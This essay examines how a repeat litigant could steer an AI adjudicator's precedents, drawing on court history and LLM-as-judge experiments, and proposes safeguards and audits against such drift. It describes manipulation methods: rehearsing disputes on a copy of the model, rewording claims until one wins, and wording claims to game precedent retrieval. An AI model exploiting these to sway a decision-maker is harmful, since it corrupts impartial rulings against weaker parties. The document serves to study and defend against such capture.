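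In Chen and Eraslan's *Learning While Setting Precedents* (2020), a decision maker investigates more carefully in the early periods if its rulings will bind it later, because early mistakes then matter more. It investigates less as precedents accumulate. Binding rulings can make mistakes persist, but the extra care at the start may more than make up for them. This would help against Alder if the early disputes covered a fair range of claims. If Alder chose those disputes, the adjudicator might investigate the surgeon's dispute very carefully and still learn little about childhood education.

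### The House of Lords, 1898 to 1966

In *London Tramways v London County Council* (1898), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that it was bound by its own past decisions and so could not overrule them. In July 1966 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Gardiner, announced that it would still normally follow them but would depart from one when this appeared right. Between those dates, the Lords could distinguish a precedent, and Parliament could change the law by statute.

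*Duncan v Cammell Laird* (1942) shows how such a court can preserve a repeat player's advantage. The submarine *Thetis* had sunk during sea trials in 1939, and families of the dead sued its builder and asked to see its plans. The Lords refused, which is understandable in wartime, but they also held that a court must accept a minister's properly made objection to producing a document, a rule that covered far more than submarine plans.

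The government could rely on that broad rule for ordinary documents until *Conway v Rimmer* (1968). A former probationary constable wanted to see police reports about himself, and the Lords held that judges could inspect such documents and weigh the competing interests. The Lords still thought the families' case had reached the right result. The government probably didn't choose the *Thetis* case for its effect on later disputes, so this is not an example of capture, but it does show that a broad rule from a case with unusually favourable facts can last for decades. Alder would hope for the same result from the surgeon's dispute.

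Sometimes Parliament corrected the law before the courts did. In 1929, in a Scottish case about a boy killed by colliery machinery, the Lords held that landowners owed trespassing children very little protection. Parliament replaced the rule for Scotland in 1960, but it lasted in England until 1972, when the Lords moved away from it in a case about a boy badly burned on an electrified railway line.

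The House of Lords had bound itself to follow its own precedents, and it ended that restriction simply by announcing the change. An AI adjudicator that interprets its own founding rules might also decide that those rules don't require it to follow precedent, and a campaigner could try to persuade it of this. If the founders want precedent to bind the adjudicator, they have to say so in the founding rules or give someone else the power to enforce it.

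### When binding helps and when it hurts

Suppose the free rule is faithful to the founding rules and the payment rule came from Alder's campaign. The judge is again impartial, and litigants challenge the free rule nine times a decade and the payment rule three times. Miceli's model then gives the share of the next 20 years that leavers would spend under the payment rule.

| Rule at the start | β = 0.9 | β = 0.5 |
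|---|---|---|
| Free rule | 31% | 63% |
| Payment rule | 90% | 79% |

Strong precedent helps leavers a great deal if the first ruling adopts the faithful rule, and hurts them somewhat less if it doesn't. The two effects balance when the first ruling has a 25% chance of adopting the faithful rule, which is also the share of time that rule would hold in the long run. Founders should therefore make precedent strong if they expect the first ruling to be faithful more often than later contested rulings would be, as long as the number of challenges stays the same. They should make it weaker if Alder can choose the first disputes, or if they expect circumstances to change so much that a faithful ruling today would be a bad one in 50 years.

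Binding precedent is less risky when the adjudicator can distinguish or overrule past rulings. Distinguishing helps most if leavers have good advocates, and overruling is safest if the adjudicator's views are stable and sound. If Alder has influenced the choice of a new AI model as adjudicator, strong precedent protects better, because the old rulings constrain the new model.

The strength of precedent can depend on who is challenging it. Baker and Mezzetti suggest that if one party is better placed to bring disputes, a court should lean against that party when relying on precedent, because the cases it sees are a biased sample. If the adjudicator uses a β of 0.9 when Alder challenges a precedent but 0.5 when a leaver does, the payment rule holds 37.5% of the time in the long run, instead of 75%. But this treats the two sides unequally. It also requires the adjudicator to know who is behind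 each challenge, which would give Alder a reason to fund disputes in other people's names.

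## What changes when the judge is an AI

The founders can set rules for how much weight a past ruling should carry, but only experiments can show how much weight an AI actually gives it. Researchers have begun to run such experiments, but they have tested single disputes rather than litigation campaigns, and have mostly used models that have since been replaced.

### A war crimes appeal and a car accident

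Spamann and Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide the appeal of a military chief who had supplied another army while it committed war crimes. The legal question was whether he could be guilty without having directed his help specifically at the crimes. Some judges received a precedent supporting his conviction, and the others received one supporting his acquittal. The researchers also varied the defendant's character. In one version he regretted the war and worked for reconciliation, and in the other he mocked the tribunal. They later repeated the experiment with 91 law students.

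Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times, 25 for each combination of precedent and defendant. Their results imply roughly these shares of decisions that upheld the conviction:

| | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supported conviction | 98% | 92% | 65% |
| Precedent supported acquittal | 76% | 60% | 86% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 90% | 77% | 56% |
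| Unsympathetic defendant | 84% | 77% | 93% |

The precedent changed GPT-4o's conviction rate by 22 percentage points, while the defendant's character made no significant difference. The human judges were much harder on the unsympathetic defendant, although none of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. They also convicted more often when the precedent supported acquittal than when it supported conviction, though this may be chance, given the small sample.

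GPT-4o followed precedent more than the judges did, but it still upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of the runs where the precedent pointed the other way. The precedent was only persuasive, so the model was free to depart from it. Posner and Saran suspect that the model also tends to uphold lower-court decisions. It also worked from summaries, because the precedent and the trial judgment were too long for it to read in full.

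When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, sympathy still had no effect on its decisions, but the effect of precedent disappeared. The designers of an AI adjudicator could likewise weaken precedent by accident with an instruction about something else.

Posner and Saran then ran the experiment 14 more times, on seven models at different settings. Precedent had the expected effect in 13 of these runs, including both with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The exception was GPT-4.1 at one randomness setting, where it tended to rule against the precedent, though it followed the precedent at another setting. Sympathy mattered in a few runs, and in one of them the model was harder on the sympathetic defendant.

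The second study uses a more ordinary dispute. A passenger badly hurt in a car accident is owed $750,000 for pain and similar losses under Nebraska law, but Kansas law caps the sum at $250,000. The judge must decide which state's law applies. A court in Wyoming must use the law of the state where the accident happened, while a court in South Dakota must use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to mean the state where both people lived.

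Klerman and Spamann found that 61 federal judges chose the legally correct state only 52% of the time. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 the same case 200 times, and it chose correctly every time, as did Gemini 3 Pro. Older models ranged from 50% to 92%. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always chose the state where both people lived, even when the Wyoming rule required the other one.

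The judges may have been less careless than the 52% figure suggests. They applied the cap in 31% of cases, while the designers' reading of the law called for it in 46%, so some judges may have been trying to avoid an unfair result. Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer. GPT-5 read it the same way every time, while human judges read it in more than one way. "Reasonable terms", the phrase in the three communities' founding rule, is similarly open to interpretation.

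If an AI adjudicator resembled GPT-5, Alder would gain little by picking leavers who are hard to like. But Alder might gain more from each precedent, and the adjudicator would be less likely than a human judge to resist an unjust result. The twenty-year-old man, whose case comes after three rulings for Alder, may need a judge who resists. This is an inference from how models apply a rule or a single precedent, since neither study tested whether they extend a series of rulings step by step.

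In Yao and colleagues' newer refund experiment, however, the largest Claude and GPT models did not tend to follow the past decisions they saw. The most capable models may follow precedent closely when they act as judges in a legal system that values it, but much less when nobody has told them what past decisions are for.

### When the wording changes the answer

Other studies find models much less consistent. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 insurance disputes. They worded each question nine ways, for example "is John covered?", "is John not covered?" and "do you disagree that John is covered?" Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same answer to all nine versions. The researchers warn that this invites "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords a question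 until the model gives the answer they want.

That result makes current models look worse than they probably are. Most of the 15 models were small, the strongest was GPT-4 from 2023, and the researchers took each model's first word as its answer, so the models couldn't reason first. Some questions contained double negatives that people find hard too. Even so, GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine versions in 68 of the 138 disputes. When Posner and Saran changed GPT-5's instructions in the car accident case, it still chose correctly every time. But they also cite work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in which some models changed their answers on up to half of a set of legal disputes when asked exactly the same question again.

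A model can also make consistent judgments that differ from those of other models. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Each model judged whether the replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", there was disagreement in over 85% of conversations.

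The models leaned towards broad readings on average, but not on every rule. Telling all five models to use the same method of interpretation, such as following the text closely, usually reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules. An AI adjudicator's reading of "reasonable terms" could therefore depend on which model the founders chose, even before Alder brought its first dispute.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) argues against treating such disagreement only as an error to remove. Where reasonable people read a rule differently, disagreement among five models at least shows that there is a choice to make, which agreement would hide. On this view, GPT-5's perfect score is less reassuring for an open standard than for a clear rule, because a consistent judge can make a contestable choice look like the only possible one.

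### Citing rulings and training on them

An AI adjudicator could consult its past rulings when it decides a new dispute, or its designers could train it on them. *Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) proposes doing both with the rulings of a human court. AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and these contain phrases as vague as "reasonable terms". Darmon and Reed want each company to set up a court of perhaps five to seven full-time staff to interpret these documents. The next model would be trained on examples from the court's published opinions, and current models could consult them.

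*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes a public court that would build a similar collection under a constitution drafted with citizens. Abiri expects companies, civil society groups, citizens and social movements to bring most of the cases. Some of these would be repeat players, so the collection would probably over-represent the disputes they wanted decided.

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, built a system that bases new decisions on past ones. It finds the past cases whose wording is closest to the new case, and a person or a language model marks each one as a precedent or not applicable. The precedents then determine the decision. Chen and Zhang tested the system on moderating online comments and rating how toxic posts were. In four of the five groups they studied, language models using precedents matched the group's own judgments 21 to 33 percentage points more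 often than language models using written guidelines. The improvement appeared only when the decision-maker could not depart from the precedents.

This is good evidence that precedents can help an AI apply vague standards, provided the stored decisions reflect the group's judgments, which Alder's 30 selected rulings would not. The search step also gives Alder something new to exploit. If the system finds precedents by similarity of wording, Alder can draft its claim against the bookkeeper in the language of the surgeon's ruling, so that the search returns the surgeon's case first and leaves out less helpful ones.

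Still, when an adjudicator consults a record, people can see what it consulted. Suppose it orders the bookkeeper to pay and cites the surgeon's ruling. The bookkeeper's advocate can answer that the surgeon signed an agreement and the bookkeeper didn't, so the adjudicator should distinguish her case. Abiri values citation because it lets people argue that a precedent doesn't fit or was wrong from the start. The cited ruling may not be the real reason for the decision, just as the reasons given by the judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned sympathy. But overseers can check by deleting the surgeon's ruling from the record and asking the adjudicator to decide the bookkeeper's dispute again.

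Training makes all of this harder. Suppose the designers train the next version of the adjudicator on Alder's 30 victories. Each one slightly changes the numbers inside the model that produce its decisions. The new version may then apply the idea that training creates a debt and order the bookkeeper to pay without citing a precedent, so his advocate has none to distinguish. If the adjudicator later overrules the surgeon's case, the ruling loses its formal authority, but its effect on the model remains. To measure that effect, the designers would have to train another version without the ruling and compare the two. Abiri cites a 2023 estimate that retraining some language models could cost up to $10 million.

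Caputo suggests that researchers might learn from *jurisprudence constante*, the doctrine that only a consistent line of rulings is binding. Ordinary training may already work somewhat like this, because a pattern repeated across many examples usually affects a model more than a single example. If so, Alder would want many similar wins, even in small disputes that add nothing new to the law.

But a few examples may be enough. Darmon and Reed cite research in which models trained on very few, very good examples applied the moral norms in them to quite different cases. They consider this an advantage over Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings on social media posts applied only to nearly identical content. For Alder, it would mean that a well-reasoned ruling on the surgeon could influence disputes about apprentices, databases and childhood education that nobody had in mind at the time.

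The two methods also work at different speeds. A live record can change the next decision within minutes, while training only takes effect in the next version because, as Abiri points out, nobody can constantly retrain a model that is already in use. The delay gives overseers time to review the rulings and leave some out of the training data. It also gives Alder a reason to bring its strongest claims shortly before the training cutoff.

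### One judge that never retires

A campaigner in a human system has to persuade many judges. If one accepts a weak argument, another may reject it, and the disagreement shows that the question is open. Posner and Saran think this variety may be a strength of human courts that AI cannot yet reproduce. With a single AI adjudicator, an argument that exploits a flaw in its reasoning could work in every dispute where the flaw matters, and there would be no dissenting opinion for later leavers to quote.

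Human judges also have ways to keep a question open. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe judges who decide only the dispute in front of them and avoid grand theories, and courts that decline to rule because a dispute has come too early. They worry that language models tend instead to settle on one meaning of an unclear term and present it confidently. That answer can become the default when other people and systems reuse it, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call "interpretive lock-in". An adjudicator that offered a full theory of "reasonable terms" in the surgeon's dispute would have answered questions before any bookkeeper or schoolchild had a chance to argue them.

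The founders could replace the single adjudicator with a panel of different models. The disagreements that He and colleagues found suggest the panel would often split, which would at least show where the rule is unclear. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that models from a few large developers may come to resolve unclear terms in the same way. If so, a panel of models trained on much the same text might add little to a single model's judgment.

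Because the adjudicator doesn't retire, what Alder learns about it could stay useful for a century, as long as its designers don't change it. An insurer may spend years working out which arguments a human judge dislikes, only for that knowledge to become useless when she leaves the bench. But Alder could not wait for a friendlier judge, as American litigants have done.

### Rehearsing disputes on a copy

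In the mathematical model of strategic litigation, the campaigner knows exactly how the high court will rule. No human litigant knows that, but a party with a copy of an AI adjudicator could come close. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all 25 runs of each version of the car accident case, so one run of a version was enough to predict the other 24. Even without a copy, Alder could practise on a similar model and check its predictions against published rulings.

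Darmon and Reed see predictability as a benefit because businesses could find out in advance how a model will treat them. The surgeon would also benefit if she could learn the consequences of leaving before she signed. But access to a copy of the model would also make prompt shopping easier. Suppose each rewording of a weak claim has an independent 5% chance of turning a loss into a win. If Alder tries 14 versions on a copy, it has a slightly better than even chance of finding one that works, and it needs to file only that version.

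Predictability could also change which disputes reach a ruling. If Alder and the leaver can both consult an accurate copy of the judge, they will agree on who would win, and if they care only about the money, they will settle and save their legal costs. The disputes that still reach a ruling will be those that somebody wants decided for the sake of the precedent.

Suppose the two sides' legal costs total 100 coins. When the copy predicts that Alder will win, Alder insists on a ruling only if the precedent is worth more than 100 coins to it in later disputes. When the copy predicts a loss, Alder drops the claim. The record then contains only rulings that Alder won and expects to use again. Cedar cannot easily add victories of its own, because Alder can forgive any debt that Cedar would successfully contest.

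If everyone can use the copy, leavers get something in return. The bookkeeper can ask it about his own case and learn that he would win, even though no published ruling protects people like him. But the prediction isn't binding, and if the adjudicator gives weight to its growing record of Alder's victories, an up-to-date copy will eventually give him a different answer.

### Cheap lawsuits

AI will probably also make it cheaper to bring a dispute. *Hyperlaw* (Thompson, 2026) examines what this could do to human courts. AI can help lawyers write fuller contracts that specify in advance who is responsible for what, so fewer disputes arise. But it also makes lawsuits cheaper, so people have less reason to write careful contracts or settle out of court. More disputes would then reach a judge, and precedents could change faster.

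The surgeon's dispute with Alder shows how the second effect works. Their disagreement about the odds was worth 20,000 coins, so they would settle if legal costs came to 30,000. Thompson cites a study in which AI raised law students' productivity by as much as 130%. If the costs were entirely for lawyers' time, a gain of that size would cut them to about 13,000, and the dispute would go to a ruling. A shared, accurate copy of the adjudicator would work against this by removing the disagreement.

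Thompson expects the law to change fastest in areas such as accidents and defamation, where the parties usually have no contract. Where contracts are common, the two effects work in opposite directions, and he makes no firm prediction. Of Alder's disputes, the surgeon's involves a contract, and better drafting could prevent many like it. Children don't negotiate terms before starting school, so the law on childhood education would be more exposed to frequent challenges.

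Cheaper disputes don't necessarily favour Alder. In the earlier example based on Miceli's model, the payment rule held 75% of the time because Alder went to court three times as often as leavers. If AI advocates made both sides sue ten times as often, the rule would still hold 75% of the time, but it would be overturned and restored ten times as often. If AI advocates mainly helped leavers who previously couldn't afford to sue, and leavers came to sue as often as Alder, the rule would hold 50% of the time.

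Much therefore depends on who gets the cheap advocates. Even if leavers have them too, Alder could spend more by having its AI search millions of possible claims for the most useful ones, which few leavers would have reason to do. Thompson also points out that overloaded courts may raise their fees or make it harder to qualify to sue. An AI adjudicator that can handle any number of disputes might not need to do either. If it did charge a high flat fee, the first people deterred would be leavers with a single small claim, whose disputes are the ones that would balance the record.

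### Would a far more capable judge see through it?

Everything so far assumes that Alder can manage the adjudicator's view of the law. An AI far more capable than any human judge might notice what Alder was doing and allow for it. It would remember every dispute, see that Alder never lets a sympathetic leaver's claim reach a ruling, and know that 30 strong claims are not a fair sample. Before ruling on the surgeon, it could also work out how it would rule in the missing disputes, such as those of the bookkeeper and the man of twenty, and then give reasons in her case that don't affect theirs. If it did this reliably, the order in which Alder brought its disputes would matter much less.

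Several methods that work on human judges would probably fail against an AI adjudicator that remembered the full reasoning of old rulings and was never too busy to correct a small error.

However, noticing a campaign doesn't by itself give a judge grounds to rule against the campaigner. The surgeon signed the agreement and Alder paid for her training. If she owes the money, Alder's plans for the precedent don't change that. An adjudicator that gave Alder's claim less weight because of those plans would treat Alder unjustly. A court that reasoned this way in 1936 might have rejected Donald Murray's claim because the NAACP had chosen him with later cases in mind. A party's long-term strategy may be as irrelevant to a single dispute as a defendant's charm. The models in Posner and Saran's experiments mostly disregarded such things, and GPT-4o did so even when told to consider them. A more capable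 model with the same training might detect the whole campaign and disregard it as irrelevant.

Each of Alder's victories may be right on its own facts, in which case the adjudicator has nothing to discount. But if the adjudicator decides every dispute correctly and nothing else constrains it, it will order the surgeon to pay and later release the man of twenty, because correct rulings in the first three disputes cannot make a wrong ruling in the fourth correct. Alder can succeed against such a judge only if something extends the earlier rulings beyond what their own facts justify.

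Stare decisis could do this if the adjudicator had once given too broad a reason. A very capable judge would make that mistake less often, though it would still meet unforeseen facts. Its rulings could also mislead other systems, such as a cheaper one that handles routine disputes or a later version of the adjudicator that learns from the record. In that case, the capable judge would have made no error, and its skill in the original disputes would not protect the people the other system rules against.

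The hardest cases are those that the founding rules don't settle, and the bookkeeper's dispute may be one of them. A more intelligent judge can better foresee the consequences of each ruling, but it can't discover a decision that the founders never made. Alder can bring such disputes when the surrounding precedents favour it, which gives a judge that values consistency a legitimate reason to rule for Alder. A capable judge that is free to depart from its precedents should still refuse to extend them to the man of twenty if he clearly owes nothing under the founding rules, but it might extend them if his case is open too.

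The adjudicator's advantage also depends on how capable it is compared with the advocates and its human overseers. If Alder can hire AI advocates as able as the adjudicator, they can search for open questions as effectively as it can and design disputes to suit its habits. If the adjudicator is far more capable than every advocate, it can supply the arguments that a poor leaver failed to make, and Alder's money buys less. But human overseers would then find it hard to tell whether a ruling against Alder fairly allowed for its campaign or was biased against Alder.

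## Safeguards and how to test for drift

Alder's campaign works only if it can choose its disputes, stretch each ruling to cover the next dispute, and keep what it has won. The founders could interfere with any of these. Nobody has yet had to protect an AI adjudicator, so the evidence comes from human institutions that limit their cases for other reasons, often because they receive too many.

### Letting the adjudicator choose

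The US Supreme Court chooses about 60 cases to hear from several thousand petitions a year. An AI adjudicator with the same freedom could put off the surgeon's dispute until the bookkeeper's and the twenty-year-old's had also arisen, then decide all three together. Alder would no longer control the order of decisions, but it could still settle disputes before the adjudicator decided them. Civil rights groups did this in Sharon Taxman's case, paying to settle it after the Supreme Court had agreed to hear it.

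Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that when Meta changes its mind after the Board has selected a case, the Board can still issue a "summary" decision on what Meta originally did. An adjudicator with this power could let Alder forgive the bookkeeper's debt and still rule that he never owed it. But Alder would respond by settling before the adjudicator selected the dispute.

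Whoever selects the cases also gains power. Under its charter, the Oversight Board is to look for cases that could do most to guide future decisions, from a pool chosen by its staff (Oversight Board, 2023). Arab News reported that the Board received more than a million appeals and issued 20 decisions in the period covered by its first annual report. When so few appeals lead to a decision, a slight bias in selection could matter more than any bias in the rulings.

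American federal courts turn away people who lack standing, usually because the defendant has not injured them personally. *The Evolution of Standing and the Need for Foundational Realism* (2025) argues that these decisions often reflect how much the justices sympathise with the claim. If Alder had influenced the adjudicator's training, letting it choose its own cases would make things worse, because the same bias would affect which disputes it heard and how it decided them.

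An AI adjudicator may be able to rule on every case it receives, in which case it only has to choose which rulings become precedents. Appeals Centre Europe (2025), which settles disputes between users and social media platforms, made more than 1,500 decisions between November 2024 and August 2025. Darmon and Reed count fewer than 250 decisions by the Oversight Board in five years.

### Leaving the order to chance

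Stearns (2013), in *Grains of Sand or Butterfly Effect*, defends standing rules because they make it harder for litigants to arrange the order of cases. His argument starts from judges whose preferences go round in a circle, like those of the nine justices in Volokh's example. Suppose a panel of three AI models has to choose a rule on schooling:

| Model | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
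|---|---|---|---|
| A | No debt | Debt for upper school only | Debt for all schooling |
| B | Debt for upper school only | Debt for all schooling | No debt |
| C | Debt for all schooling | No debt | Debt for upper school only |

Precedent stops the panel from going back to a rule it has rejected. Alder wants a debt for all schooling, so it first brings a dispute that makes the panel choose between no debt and a debt for upper school. The panel chooses no debt by two to one. Alder then brings a dispute between no debt and a debt for all schooling, and wins by two to one. Each possible first dispute leads to a different rule, so a campaigner could get any of the three by choosing the order.

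If a campaigner has to wait for someone with a real injury, the order in which cases reach the court depends more on chance. Stearns accepts that the order still shapes the law, but thinks the result is more legitimate when no litigant has chosen the order. His critic Jonathan Siegel thinks standing rules throw only a "few grains of sand" into the machinery. *Standing and Spending* (2013) likewise observes that when a court turns one plaintiff away, another can often raise the same claim. Stearns replies that a delay of two to four years is long enough for justices to leave and for lower courts to issue their own rulings.

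That reply is weaker for an adjudicator that never retires, since Alder can wait four years and face the same judge. Standing requirements would also do little against a party with as many real departures as Alder. Stearns himself mentions the applicants who challenged the University of Michigan's admissions policies in 2003. They had standing, but they may have wanted a precedent at least as much as admission.

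Selecting disputes at random is a more direct safeguard. In the earlier example, Alder had 100 disputes, settled 70 and won about 25 of the other 30. Suppose the adjudicator instead draws 20 of the 100 at random and rules on them, and only those rulings become precedents. Alder will have settled about 14 of the 20. The settlements stand, and the rulings on those disputes affect only the record, in which Alder now wins about 10 of 20.

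People who have already settled have little reason to argue well, so the adjudicator would have to appoint advocates for both sides. Some people also settled to keep their affairs private. A small sample can also miss important questions. If only one of the 100 disputes concerns childhood education, the draw has an 80% chance of leaving it out.

Alder could adapt by never billing leavers who might win, which would leave no disputes from them to sample. The adjudicator should therefore sample from a list of everyone who has left Alder, whether or not anyone complained.

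### Deciding hypothetical disputes at the start

The adjudicator could rule on a wide range of invented disputes before any community brings a real one. Alder would then lose the advantage of going first. In the mathematical model of strategic litigation, 20 randomly chosen rulings left Alder almost no room to move the boundary.

American federal courts cannot give advisory opinions. In 1793 the justices of the Supreme Court declined to answer President Washington's questions about neutrality, and federal courts have refused such requests ever since. One argument for the ban is that opponents with something to lose bring out facts that nobody thinks to put in a hypothetical. Canada's Supreme Court does answer questions from the government. In 1998, while Quebec was still part of Canada, it advised that the province could not secede on its own, but that a clear vote to leave would oblige the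 rest of the country to negotiate the terms of its departure.

The danger is that whoever asks the question also frames it. Under the Oversight Board's charter, only Meta can request an advisory opinion that isn't tied to a case. If Alder alone had that right, it would ask about surgeons who had signed agreements. The three communities would do better to write the hypotheticals together, or to have software generate them from a wide range of ages, debts and promises.

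He et al. similarly rewrote rules that their models interpreted differently, to reduce disagreement across 5,000 conversations. The founders could use this method to find the unclear parts of "reasonable terms" while they can still change the wording. But the models might agree because they share a mistake.

A large set of early rulings would also lock in the views of the adjudicator's first version before it had seen how departures affect anyone. Meanwhile, Alder would look for a fact missing from all the hypotheticals, such as a copied medical database.

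### Narrow rulings

If each ruling covered only disputes almost identical to it, Alder's victory over the surgeon would not help it against the engineer. Meta's Oversight Board works roughly this way. Its charter calls its past decisions "highly persuasive" in similar cases, but Meta only has to consider extending a decision to "identical content with parallel context", where that is feasible. Darmon and Reed think this narrow reach was the Board's deepest mistake, because correcting a few posts makes no difference among billions. However, it could also help protect an adjudicator from capture.

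In practice, the Board gained influence through the recommendations it attaches to its decisions, which Meta must answer but may refuse. Meta had answered 326 of them by the end of 2025, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026). The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* puts the share implemented at 75%. In one case, the Board argued that an Iranian protest slogan was political rhetoric and not a threat. Meta changed its policy, and Instagram posts containing the slogan rose by 29% on the accounts measured. A campaigner before such a body would therefore try to influence its recommendations.

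Narrow rulings can also cause widespread harm if software applies them automatically. Meta keeps a bank of images that reviewers have judged to break its rules, and removes each one whenever it reappears. A Colombian cartoon about police violence got into the bank by mistake. One such mistake can affect thousands or even millions of posts.

Narrow rulings hurt leavers in much the same way as having no precedent, because Alder can afford to argue the same point 50 times. They also don't prevent gradual drift. Alder moved from the weaver's case to the carpenter's to the apprentice's without any ruling going further than the dispute required.

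### Expiry dates and fresh decisions

Rulings could lapse after 15 years unless the adjudicator renewed them. Alder would then have to keep winning to preserve its rule. The US Supreme Court came close to setting an expiry date in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, one of the Michigan cases of 2003. It let universities consider race in admissions but expected this to be unnecessary in 25 years. In 2023, after several justices had been replaced, the Court in effect ended the practice five years early. This is weak evidence because the Court had stated an expectation rather than a binding deadline, but it suggests that an expiry date may do little to protect a ruling before it arrives.

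Alder would know exactly when its rulings lapsed and could have another ideal surgeon ready, so an adjudicator that uses expiry dates should reopen each question with a randomly chosen dispute. Expiry also makes planning harder. Someone who begins ten years of training in the sixth year of a 15-year ruling cannot know what she will owe when she qualifies.

Deciding old disputes afresh would avoid some of this uncertainty. Every few years, a copy of the adjudicator without access to precedents would decide a sample of past disputes. If the copy disagreed with an original ruling, the adjudicator would rehear the question, and the ruling would stand until then.

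A fixed schedule matters because ordinary appeals are bad at finding this kind of error. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* covers work by Daughety and Reinganum, who point out that the US Supreme Court seldom reviews a question on which the lower courts agree, even if those courts have only copied one another. Alder's campaign would produce the same kind of agreement if it succeeded.

The main drawback is that the copy also loses whatever the adjudicator has learned from hard disputes, so it may repeat mistakes that later rulings corrected. Its disagreement with a ruling should prompt a review, but shouldn't be enough to overrule the ruling. Alder would shift its attention to the copy's remaining sources, which are its training and the scholarly writing it can find.

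### Disclosing settlements and funders

If Alder had to report its settlements, the adjudicator could see that the 30 disputes on the record were the strongest of 100. Leavers would also learn what others had paid and bargain harder. But many people want their settlements kept private, and Alder could hide the terms by offering a leaver a job or a house instead of money.

Rules requiring parties to disclose their funding would show when Alder was paying for a dispute between Birch and Cedar. The US Supreme Court already requires most outside groups that file briefs to reveal whether anyone else helped pay for the briefs. These rules cover only money spent on a case, so they would miss a body like the Federalist Society.

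Publishing names can be dangerous. Alabama once demanded a list of the NAACP's members in the state, who risked their jobs and safety if the list became public. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the state could not have it. The three communities could reduce this danger by disclosing who paid for a claim only to the overseers, who would use the information to choose which rulings to audit. The adjudicator doesn't need it to decide whether a claim is sound.

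### What the safeguards would have done to the NAACP

| Safeguard | Likely effect on the NAACP's campaign |
|---|---|
| The court chooses its cases | Little, since the Supreme Court already chose most of its own |
| Only randomly drawn disputes set precedents | A primary school case probably comes first and loses |
| Hypothetical disputes at the start | The justices of 1896 approve segregation at every level of education |
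| Narrow rulings | The NAACP has to sue each state, and perhaps each university, separately |
| Rulings expire after 25 years | *Plessy* comes up for renewal in 1921 and 1946 |
| Fresh decisions without precedents | Helpful if the judges are fairer than those of 1896 |
| Public disclosure of funders | Supporters in the South face retaliation |

Random selection, early hypotheticals and narrow rulings could each have stopped the campaign, which had little money. Letting precedents expire would probably not have helped the NAACP in 1921, since the Court still unanimously upheld school segregation in 1927. But by 1946 the NAACP had won *Gaines*, and with expiry it would not have needed to persuade the Court to overrule anything.

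A milder form of random selection would add randomly drawn disputes to those the parties bring, rather than replace them. The NAACP's campaign could then have continued, because Murray's victory would still have counted. Alder's victories would count too, but alongside some of the defeats it had avoided. The founders can also combine early hypotheticals with scheduled fresh decisions so that a bad start doesn't last, though they would still be relying on later versions of the adjudicator to be wiser than the first.

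### Replaying the record in shuffled orders

Abiri proposes that independent auditors test AI systems on simulated cases. Overseers could also rerun an AI from a saved copy to test how it reached its present rules.

Suppose the record contains 40 rulings on departures, including those on the surgeon, the engineer, the bookkeeper and the man of twenty. A woman of twenty with the same upbringing now leaves Alder, and the adjudicator orders her to pay. To test this ruling, the overseers take a copy of the adjudicator from before the first dispute and give it the 40 disputes in a random order. The copy adds each of its rulings to a new record, which it consults in the next dispute, and then decides the woman's case last. The overseers do this 200 times with different orders, and another 200 times with the original order to see how much the answer varies by chance. The results below are invented.

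| Order of the 40 disputes | Runs | She pays | She owes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Shuffled | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Shuffled, with the engineer before the man of twenty | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Shuffled, with the man of twenty before the engineer | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Today's ruling changes in 60% of runs when the order of the cases is shuffled, compared with 5% when the order stays the same. Most of the difference depends on whether the engineer or the 20-year-old man came first, so the overseers know which rulings to re-examine. On the panel with circular preferences, today's rule would change in two-thirds of the possible orders.

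This shows that the order mattered, but not that Alder gained from it by design. The overseers could test every rule on departures. Suppose 12 of them depend heavily on the order, and in 10 of those the original order was better for Alder than a typical shuffle. An accidental order would help Alder about as often as it hurt, and would produce 10 or more out of 12 only about 2% of the time. That figure assumes the 12 rules are independent, so the evidence is weaker if one early ruling influenced several of them.

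The audit would miss a bias present in every run. If the founding rules favour communities over leavers, or if training has biased the adjudicator toward the view that children owe their towns for their schooling, the woman pays in all 200 shuffles and the rule looks stable. If designers have trained the adjudicator on its own record, the overseers need a version from before that training for the audit.

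Shuffling also assumes that the disputes would have arisen in any order, but Alder may have started giving schoolchildren written notice only because an earlier ruling made notice valuable. The lawyers' briefs also depend on the order, since the one against the bookkeeper cites the surgeon's case. The overseers would have to remove such references or have AI advocates write new briefs for each run.

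Alder could run the same audit on its own copy and choose disputes that lead to the same rule in any order, as its win at 0.45 and loss at 0.95 did.

### Removing one party's disputes

A second audit would catch those two rulings. The overseers delete every dispute that Alder brought or paid for, and a copy of the adjudicator decides the remaining ones again in their original order. This is necessary because a ruling between Birch and Cedar may have relied on a ruling in one of Alder's disputes.

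In another invented example, Alder brought 30 of the 60 disputes on record. With the full record, the adjudicator orders payment in 120 of 200 practice disputes. Without Alder's 30, it orders payment in 84. When the overseers instead remove 30 disputes at random, and repeat this several times, it orders payment in an average of 115. Alder's disputes have therefore moved the rule much further than their number would explain.

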